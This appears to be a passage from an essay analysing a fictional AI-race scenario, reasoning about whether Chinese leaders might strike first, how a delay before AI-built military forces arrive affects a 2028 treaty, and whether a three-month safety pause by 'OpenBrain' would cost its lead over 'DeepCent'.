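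Striking first might look attractive to Chinese leaders if they thought a later war was likely enough. Suppose they see a 60 percent chance of losing a war now and a 90 percent chance of losing one after America has its new arsenal. Waiting leads to defeat only if a war comes later, so it is safer unless they put the chance of that war above two thirds. The damage from even a successful war should make them more reluctant to attack. But an American government that talked openly about using superintelligence to defeat China could push their estimate of the chance of a later war above two thirds.

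A very short lag would leave the rival little time to organise an attack, while a long one would give both sides time to prepare for war or negotiate. The slowdown ending's July 2028 treaty would then come a year or more before either country had its new arsenal. Each would have fewer weapons to give up, and inspectors could count half-built factories more easily than they could assess a finished army of AI-controlled drones.

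A lag also weakens the argument against pausing AI development. In October 2027, OpenBrain's Oversight Committee fears that a slowdown would hand the lead to DeepCent, which is two months behind. But a three-month safety pause might not delay the new force at all if troops could train and factories could prepare with an older model in the meantime. Even if everything had to wait for the new model, the delay would be three months in a process that takes well over a year. Hackers, however, could use a better model almost at once, so a committee worried about cyberattacks would still have some reason to hurry.
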